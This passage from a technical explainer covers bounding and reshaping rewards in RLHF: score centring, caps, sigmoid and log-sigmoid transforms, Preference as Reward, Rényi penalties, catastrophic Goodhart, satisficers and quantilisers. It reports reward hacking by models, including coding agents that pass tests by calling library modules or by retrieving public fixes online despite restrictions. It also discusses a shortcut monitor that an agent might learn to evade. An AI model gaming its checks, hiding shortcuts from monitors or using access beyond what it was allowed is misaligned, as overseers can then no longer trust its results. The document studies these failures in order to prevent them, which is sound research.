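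They blame a part of the update that depends only on the average reward. When that average is positive, this part pulls the model towards the altered copy. The copy then takes on the model's new weights, plus the same alteration, and the error builds up. Score centring subtracts this part. For a token $y$ with reward $R$, the loss becomes

$$-R\Big(z_y - \sum_v q_v z_v\Big),$$

where $z$ are the model's logits and $q$ the copy's probabilities. This loss is linear in the logits, so on stored data it has no floor for either rewarded or punished tokens. Score centring corrects a bias and relies on frequent updates of the copy to keep training in check.

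The experiments fit this reading. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the copy only every 64 steps, score centring worked best combined with limited importance weights. When they severely rounded the copy's numbers, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30 per cent training accuracy on maths problems with score centring, 12 per cent with capped importance weights and under 5 per cent with every other method. PPO did not collapse with infrequent updates in the smaller model, but it did under rounding.

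### Better answers or fewer broken ones

Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to competition maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 70.9 per cent, while the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2 to 0.9 per cent. If unreadable verdicts count as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50 to 72 per cent. Slightly less than half of the improvement then came from producing more readable verdicts, and the rest from better judgement. They did not train a judge with plain REINFORCE, so it is unclear how much of either gain depends on the bound.

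All these experiments used maths problems or number puzzles, whose answers a program can check, and none measured refusals or harmful outputs. A very small probability of a wrong answer hardly lowers accuracy on a maths test, but a rare harmful answer can still matter. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 prompts. On-policy training with eight samples per prompt would sample one about once every 12,500 prompts, while a service handling ten million prompts would produce about 100. Storing harmful answers keeps them in the training data, but once they are a thousand times less likely than under the old policy, importance weighting reduces their contribution to the update to a thousandth.

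## What a ceiling on reward does to the best policy

When a program marks maths answers right or wrong, the reward has a built-in ceiling. No program can check whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so RLHF uses a learned reward model, whose scores have no ceiling.

Only the differences between those scores matter in training, so no particular score represents a perfect answer. The differences also add up. Suppose raters prefer each of eleven answers to the next one down 88 per cent of the time. Each difference is then 2 points, and the top answer scores 20 points more than the bottom one, even if no rater ever compared the two.

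### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a developer passes each score $r$ through a function $f$ before training on it, and let $h$ be the weight of the KL penalty (the $\beta$ of earlier formulas). For one prompt, the best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with $f(r)$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{f(r(y))/h}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{f(r(y))/h}.$$

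It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{f(r)/h}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Training may not reach the best policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. PPO and GRPO fell well short of it, while best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close.

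The next table applies the formula to an invented prompt with four possible answers. The "exploit" is a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 20.

| Answer | Score | Reference probability | Raw score, $h=1$ | Cap at 4, $h=1$ | Cap at 2, $h=1$ | Sigmoid of score, $h=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Good | 2 | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
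| Excellent | 4 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Exploit | 20 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.98 | $7\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $6\times10^{-6}$ |

Applying a strictly increasing function, such as the sigmoid, to the scores keeps their ranking but changes the odds between answers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this helps. A model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values these replies at 1 and 2. At $h=1$, training on those values raises the neutral reply only to 23 per cent, while training on 0 and 3 raises it to 69 per cent. With two answers, tripling the gap in this way has the same effect as cutting $h$ to a third. With more answers, a transform can also shrink some gaps more than others. The sigmoid leaves a gap of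 0.38 between scores of 0 and 2, but only 0.018 between 4 and 20.

A hard cap gives every answer above it the same reward, so the odds of those answers relative to one another stay as they were under the reference model. With the cap at 2, excellent answers remain a third as common as good ones. The cap stops the exploit, but it also removes the incentive to produce excellent answers rather than good ones.

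Wang and colleagues work out which reward between 0 and $B$ serves the user best. It gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the political example with $B=3$. They stress that a cap alone isn't enough, because the result also depends on how rewards are assigned below the cap. But their theorem assumes that the developer knows the user's true values. If the reward model is flawed, an answer that exploits the flaw would score above the threshold and get the same boost as the best answers.

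If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{1/h}$. The same limit holds for any group of answers. At $h=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that appears in one in a million reference answers can reach at most 2.2 per cent of answers. At $h=0.005$ the factor is about $7\times10^{86}$, which is too large to restrain the policy in practice. A 100-token answer could become almost certain even if the reference model gave each of its tokens a probability of only 14 per cent.

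The actual increase can be much smaller than this limit. In the table's example, lowering $h$ to 0.005 with the sigmoid would raise the exploit's probability only to about 0.0004, because excellent answers already score 0.98 out of 1. If the best honest answer scored 0.5, the exploit's probability relative to that answer would grow by a factor of $e^{100}$. A ceiling therefore protects best when ordinary good answers score close to it.

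### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

The exploit wins under the raw score because $e^{20}$ outweighs the exploit's rarity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors can be arbitrarily large. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error.

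Whether the formula gives a best policy depends on how quickly large scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. If the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed scores, $Z$ is infinite at every $h$, so the formula doesn't give a best policy, and the objective can be made arbitrarily large despite the KL penalty.

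Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct such a policy by making answers that score above some threshold $t$ slightly more common and leaving all other answers in their old proportions. Suppose, for example, that the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t \ge 1$. Each row below describes a policy that raises the average reward by about 10 points.

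| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of a score above $t$ | New probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.067 | 0.68 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.0067 | 0.098 | 10.7 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.0000067 | 0.0002 | 17.6 |

The last column is for a different penalty, described below. In the bottom row, the policy gives one of these extreme answers about seven times in a million and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This produces a gain of 10 points with a KL divergence of almost zero. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

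For a language model, the theorem applies when the scores of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average, and the score depends only on the finished text. The errors need not be independent of true utility. If true utility is light-tailed, then as a policy's KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero, its true utility cannot end up higher than the reference model's. Its proxy reward can still go to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this combination catastrophic Goodhart.

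If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises average utility without limit. This is because the factor $e^{(V+X)/h}$ in the formula for the best policy splits into $e^{V/h}$ and $e^{X/h}$, so selecting for error does not interfere with selecting for utility.

The catastrophic policies exist in theory, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case utility might grow too. A model with a limited text length also has finitely many possible answers, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, although a few could still be enormous.

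They looked for such scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On answers written by a chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences that maximised the larger model's score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but a stronger search might find worse errors.

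Reward hacking can occur without heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and utility are dependent. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on answers with utility between −1 and 1, where its error has a variance of 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from large positive errors on these middling answers. Kwa and colleagues give the average utility of the highest-scoring answers as 0, but it approaches 1, because answers with utility near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, raising the score eventually stops improving the answers.

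A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.01 for the bottom row of the table. A cap doesn't correct errors below it. If the cap is 4 and the reward model gives a confident falsehood 3 points instead of 1, the policy still gets the 2 extra points. A cap can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

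Where the developer applies the bound also matters. Taking the sigmoid of each answer's score limits what one extreme answer can contribute, but if the sigmoid is applied to the *average* score, a rare answer with an enormous score can still push the average up. Kwa and colleagues argue that this second version makes matters worse. Once the average is high, more reward adds almost nothing, so the policy does best by reducing the KL divergence. It keeps its rare exploits and otherwise returns to the behaviour of the reference model.

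### Limiting the policy instead of the reward

A different penalty can prevent the same failure without changing the reward. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At higher orders, a large increase in a rare answer's probability raises the divergence much more. In the last column of the table above, the divergence of order 2 rises as the extreme answers become rarer, while the KL divergence falls.

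Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy when this divergence has a fixed limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max(r(y)-t,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

with the threshold $t$ set by the limit. In the example with four answers, order 2 and a threshold of 0 give probabilities of 0.6 for the good answer, 0.4 for the excellent one and 0.00002 for the exploit. The exploit becomes 20 times as likely as under the reference model. With the KL penalty and raw scores, it became almost a million times as likely.

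They also prove that any fixed limit on the divergence puts a ceiling on the gain in average reward. The proof covers tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to scale, for some positive $\theta$. This includes many heavy tails but not the $1/t^3$ tail in the table. A simpler inequality at order 2 covers that case. The gain is at most $s\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reference scores, and this bound also goes to zero as the divergence does.

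Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The ranking of answers stayed the same, but a few scores became enormous. They used scores from a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. Under the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy learned to write nonsense tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly.

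These runs all used a penalty weight of 1. The Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as the order rises, so the runs with higher orders also had a stricter penalty. A KL run with a larger weight might have avoided some of the collapse. The theoretical difference is firmer, because no finite KL weight creates a ceiling when rewards are heavy-tailed.

### Bounded utility and satisficers

Writers on AI safety were discussing similar fixes long before RLHF, usually for an imagined agent capable of making elaborate plans. Taylor et al. (2016) describe an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips. It uses every resource it has to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point with an agent whose task is to paint a car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds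 nothing. But the agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, however much more energy the first plan takes.

The utility has a ceiling of 1, which its expected value approaches but never reaches, just as a loss can have a floor but no finite minimiser. With no KL penalty, the ceiling makes no difference, and the agent always takes the more extreme plan, even though it is better by only 0.0009. With a KL penalty of weight $h$, the best policy raises the odds of the extreme plan against the modest one by less than 1 per cent at $h=0.1$, but by a factor of about 8,000 at $h=0.0001$.

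A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. In the pink-car case, it might accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This rule permits a modest plan, but it also permits every extreme plan that raises the chance to 0.99999999, so something else has to determine which one the agent chooses.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may well choose to become a maximiser. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so becoming one is a simple way to reach the target. A commenter on the post describes a case where becoming a maximiser is the only way. An agent wants an expected 9 paperclips, and a coin toss gives it either 8 or a choice between taking 9 at once and waiting for 10. As a satisficer it would take the 9, so before the toss it expects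 only 8.5. If it first turns itself into a maximiser, it would wait for the 10, which raises its expectation to 9 and meets the target.

Other commenters objected that an agent already above its target has no motive to change. Armstrong replied that it has no motive to stay as it is, either. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. One kind of satisficer applies the limit to expected utility, the other to utility itself. With a limit of 9 on *expected* paperclips, a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips is good enough, because the average is 10. With a limit of 9 on the paperclips that count, the same gamble is almost worthless. The second kind of satisficer therefore rejects it, but that agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility and has the pink-car problem. The two kinds differ in the same way as the sigmoid of an average reward and the average of a sigmoid.

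### Quantilisers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent whose decision rule limits the optimisation itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the rule. A quantiliser starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities from the reference distribution. A 0.01-quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent.

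Quantilisation makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely, so it raises expected harm by at most the same factor. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody thought to specify. If a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a market crash, a 0.01-quantiliser based on that trader has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance. Among strategies that keep this guarantee for every such measure, quantilisation gives the highest expected utility. A strategy that made any action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the guarantee for a harm attached to that action alone, so the best strategy that keeps it makes the highest-utility actions $1/q$ times as likely and drops the rest.

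The best policies under a Rényi limit approach the same rule as the order $\alpha$ goes to infinity, because the exponent $1/(\alpha-1)$ goes to zero and every answer above the threshold gets an equal boost. Similarly, best-of-N sampling with ten draws can't make any answer more than ten times as likely. A reward between 0 and 1 with $h=0.1$ allows the same maximum increase in an answer's probability as a quantiliser with $q$ of about 1 in 22,000.

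Unlike a satisficer, a quantiliser is not indifferent to building a maximiser. If humans almost never build one, a quantiliser will rarely do so either, even when that action has the highest expected utility. It can also miss good plans for the same reason. Arbital points out that a quantiliser will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely under the status quo.

A small $q$ doesn't guarantee useful actions. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilising. Raising the threshold corresponds to shrinking $q$. If errors are independent of utility and have a much heavier tail, the average true utility of the chosen options returns to that of the reference distribution as the threshold rises, because the agent increasingly selects for error. The guaranteed limit on harm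 also loosens as $q$ shrinks.

Taylor also found that quantilisers behave poorly when they act repeatedly. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses ten actions separately can make a particular sequence of them $10^{10}$ times as likely. Choosing a whole ten-step plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must then rank entire plans.

The guarantee is also weak if ordinary human actions already do a lot of harm. Suppose an ordinary action does an expected 100 units of harm and 101 units of good through side effects that the utility function omits. A 0.1-quantiliser could raise the harm to 1,000 with no matching increase in the good. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) notes that the original theorems apply when the omitted effects can only be losses.

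## Experiments with capped and saturating rewards

Reward hacking can produce answers that look impressive at a glance. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B on a reward model's raw scores. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a Las Vegas trip, the trained model wrote at length about beaches, snorkelling and spas but did not compare the prices. Another version, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, began with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". During this training, the reward model's scores kept rising while a separate AI judge preferred the answers less and less often. This suggests reward hacking rather than a general breakdown of the model, which would have lowered both measures.

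### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR). It compares an answer's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt, which come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

Each term is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. IPO also uses a preference probability as its reward, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PAR scores new answers throughout training.

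At first the policy writes answers much like the reference answers, so the difference in scores is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising an answer's score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 points adds 0.011 and from 10 to 11 adds 0.00003.

In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts with a KL weight of 0.005. Their reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70 per cent of test pairs. After one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each trained model's answers against the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations scored from 0 to 10. In the formulas, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{85}$ is the 85th percentile of the reference scores.

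| Reward | Formula | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | $r$ | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to a running range | $r$, kept between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{85})$ | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | mean of $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8 | 5.06 |

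Training can also avoid the collapse without a bound. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and leaves the resulting score unbounded, reached 60.7 per cent.

The KL weight also matters. At 0.005, one point of raw score offsets the penalty for 200 units of KL divergence, so the penalty barely constrains a policy trained on raw scores. In a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw score and improved the win rate. The 0.1 per cent in the table therefore comes from combining raw scores with a weak penalty, and a better-tuned run would have done better.

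### Why some bounded rewards failed

Clipping to a running range limits the reward at any one moment, but the range moves as the scores change. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores 20 gets a reward of 1. Once the mean has risen to 10, the same answer gets 11. The reward therefore has no fixed ceiling over a whole run, because the policy can keep raising it by raising its scores. Fu and colleagues did reduce reward hacking when they capped the score at a fixed value of 5.

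Min-max scaling also uses a moving range, but it divides by the width of that range. If the gap between the lowest and highest scores grows from 10 points to 100, each point adds a tenth as much to the reward, so the KL penalty has relatively more weight. This probably explains why min-max scaling did so much better than clipping. However, when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high.

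A reward with a fixed ceiling can also fail if it rises most steeply in the wrong place. One alternative tested against PAR was $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the score above the reference. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the slope of this one is only about 0.0004 at the start of training and peaks at 0.75 when an answer scores 3 points above the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

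A plain sigmoid of the score, with no reference answers, did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference answer. This is because the typical score can differ from prompt to prompt. If ordinary answers to one prompt score around 6, the sigmoid has a slope of 0.0025 there, so the policy gains almost no reward by improving its answers.

### Steadier training or a better target

Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR could work because bounded rewards keep the training algorithm stable, or because the sigmoid of a score measures quality better than the score itself.

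PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will eventually earn, and uses these predictions to decide which tokens to encourage. The argument about stability is that very large rewards make the critic's squared error large and erratic, and poor predictions then lead to poor policy updates. In the experiments, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier under PAR.

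Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. A more useful limit comes from the fact that PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the answer, so the variance of that reward is at most 0.25. The KL penalty adds some variance to this.

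Low variance alone was not enough. The model trained on standardised scores, which have a variance near 1 and a mean near 0, won only 0.03 per cent of comparisons. The critic may still have learned poorly, because the scaling changed throughout training. Standardised rewards also have no ceiling, so the policy could still gain reward from ever higher scores.

Further runs on HH-RLHF, a data set of conversations, help separate the two explanations. Fu and colleagues trained four base models with PPO, A2C (an older algorithm) and GRPO. PPO and A2C use a critic, but GRPO does not. In some runs on raw scores, the policy hacked the reward. In others, the score later crashed too, meaning the policy no longer succeeded even at the flawed goal. This crash happened in four of the eight raw-score runs with a critic, but in no GRPO run and no run with PAR.

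| Model and algorithm | Failure on raw scores | Final win rate, raw | Final win rate, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, A2C | Hacking, then a crash | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Hacking | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | None | 0.84 | 0.81 |

A more stable critic is the natural explanation for the missing crashes, but it doesn't account for the Llama model's results under GRPO, which has no critic. With raw scores as the reward, that model's win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 while its score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell, to 0.62, while DPO reached about 0.74. Qwen3-4B showed no sustained hacking under either reward, and the raw score did slightly better than PAR.

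The small effect under GRPO is weaker evidence for the stability explanation than it seems. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose five answers score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and the worst from 4 points to 0.018. After GRPO's division, the best answer's advantage is 0.82, compared with 1.41 for raw scores. A reward could therefore be a better target and still make little difference under GRPO.

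The best evidence that PAR improves the target comes from comparing the reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts. The two rose together up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, but the relationship weakened beyond that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. A policy trained on raw scores can keep gaining points without limit in the unreliable range, while one trained with PAR can gain at most 0.2 more. That is still two fifths of the reward available above PAR's starting value of about 0.5, which may be why the Llama run declined too.

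This also explains why the shifted sigmoid failed. It is steepest 3 points above the reference, where the predicted preference is already 0.95, so it gives the largest reward increases for improvements that the reward model can't reliably detect.

PAR had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The reward curve also levelled off during this period, which gives developers a signal to stop without a separate evaluation. Two of the paper's authors checked the AI judge on 200 pairs and put PAR's win rate at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5. They did not rate any answers from the raw-score runs.

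There is a reason not to expect much more from reshaping a learned reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. With 33,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 6.5 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, including any transformation of the scores. The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a real reward model, which generalises between similar answers, might exceed it.

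### The log-sigmoid transform

The log-sigmoid reward in the comparison comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from a different goal, which is to make the model write as the reference model would if it wrote only "good" answers, meaning those that a person would prefer to some reference answer. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good})$. It is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1 if the reward is

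$$u = \log P(\text{good}) = \log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose one answer has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 per cent chance. Training on raw scores multiplies the model's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. The log-sigmoid keeps nearly all of the incentive to improve poor answers. For an improvement from 1 to 10 per cent, the factor is 10, compared with 11 for raw scores and 1.09 for a plain sigmoid.

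The slopes of the two functions show where they differ.

| Score relative to the reference | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope of the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Well above the reference, both functions saturate at almost the same rate. Below it, the log-sigmoid keeps falling without a lower bound, so very bad answers can receive very large negative rewards.

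Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transform on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained at many KL weights and compared policies at equal distances from the starting model. At every distance, the policies trained on the transformed reward won more often according to both evaluators. Fewer of their answers had very low or very high scores. These policies also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to see a therapist or other professional.

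A saturating reward moves the policy less at any given KL weight, but this cannot explain the benefit here because the comparison is at equal distances. Fu and colleagues used one low weight for every method, which may partly explain why the log-sigmoid did worse in their experiments. The choice of reference could also have contributed. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 85th percentile lies about 2 points above the mean. The log-sigmoid then has a slope of about 0.13 for an answer 4 points above the mean, roughly seven times that of a sigmoid centred on the mean.

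The transform needs both the reference score and the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected when only differences in reward matter. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference score gave worse results than using raw scores.

The log-sigmoid transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose answer A has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, while answer B has a 99 per cent chance on helpfulness but 45 per cent on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the sum of the log-sigmoids favours A because B's extra helpfulness adds too little to offset its lower harmlessness. If the two judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference on both, which is 1.8 times as high for A as for B. The sum of log-sigmoids also worked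 better than a weighted sum of raw scores when Wang, Nagpal and colleagues picked the best of up to 191 answers. That procedure involves no training, so training stability played no part in the improvement.

### What a hard cap loses

Wang, Lin and colleagues, whose threshold reward came up in the discussion of optimal policies, also tested a hard cap. They used rewards to steer an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote, without training it. With one steering method, controlled decoding, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 2.96 with a capped one, so the cap removed nearly all the benefit. With another method, the capped reward scored 3.29 and the raw one 3.26. A sigmoid reward placed at their calculated threshold scored 3.37 with the first method and 3.40 with the second.

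The researchers attribute the loss to the cap, which erases differences among good answers. But the average score comes from an uncapped version of the same reward model that guided the steering, so a policy that ignored meaningless differences above the cap would also score lower. The experiment shows that a cap lowers the score somewhat, but not how much quality is lost.

Erasing small differences in reward can improve training if those differences are mostly noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) groups answers with nearly equal scores and gives each group a single reward. This made the reward models modestly worse at distinguishing answers but led to better policies. In one example, a policy trained on raw scores answered a riddle by repeating the phrase "possibly due to", while the policy trained on grouped scores gave a short, readable answer.

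Fewer studies have tested a floor on the reward. *LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason over long documents with a reward that can't exceed 1 but can fall without limit. Setting a floor of −1 raised the model's overall score on a long-document benchmark from 36.2 to 37.0 per cent, and scores rose slightly on all five subsets.

### Rewards that are only pass or fail

In programming tasks, a solution usually earns 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. This limits the error in the reward for any single answer, but Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that a checker can give very different behaviours the same score. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write custom code for graphics processors, some of which passed the tests by calling ready-made PyTorch modules instead.

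The Qwen Team at Alibaba documented a larger case in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They trained a coding agent on problems from GitHub, where the fix people eventually wrote is often public. They had removed later changes from each project's history and switched off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the agent still found shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. In one analysis, only 4.3 per cent of attempts retrieved a solution in this way, but 72 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent overall.

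The team then trained a second version with a monitor that read the agent's commands and penalised suspicious ones. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

| Percentage of attempts | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |

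The first version scored almost 8 points higher than the second on the reward it was trained on, but 20 points lower on the stricter measure, where its score fell sharply late in training. The second version was trained and graded with the same kind of monitor, so if the agent had learned to hide its shortcuts during training, the grading would miss them too. To reduce this risk, the team had an AI reviewer search for new shortcuts after each stage of training and added them to the monitor's list.

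A reward ceiling of 1 ensures that cheating never earns more than an honest solution. It offers little protection on hard problems, however, because equal rewards preserve the ratio of honest solutions to cheating ones. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1 per cent of attempts and by cheating in 0.1 per cent. Training that favours all passing answers equally would end with about 91 per cent honest solutions. If the honest rate started at 0.01 per cent instead, training would end with about 91 per cent cheating.

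Two-valued rewards from an AI judge have similar problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge compared two solutions and gave 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. In a preliminary experiment, the policy hacked this reward faster than a reward based on judging each solution separately. PAR also rewards an answer for beating another, so the comparison is probably not what protects PAR from hacking.

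Fixing a flawed checker sometimes stops a model from exploiting it. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which caused the checker to accept them wrongly. Adding a check on answer style stopped this. Tests for code are harder to fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a coding model's training data. In 19.4 per cent, the solution passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the problem description covered. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the correct fix.

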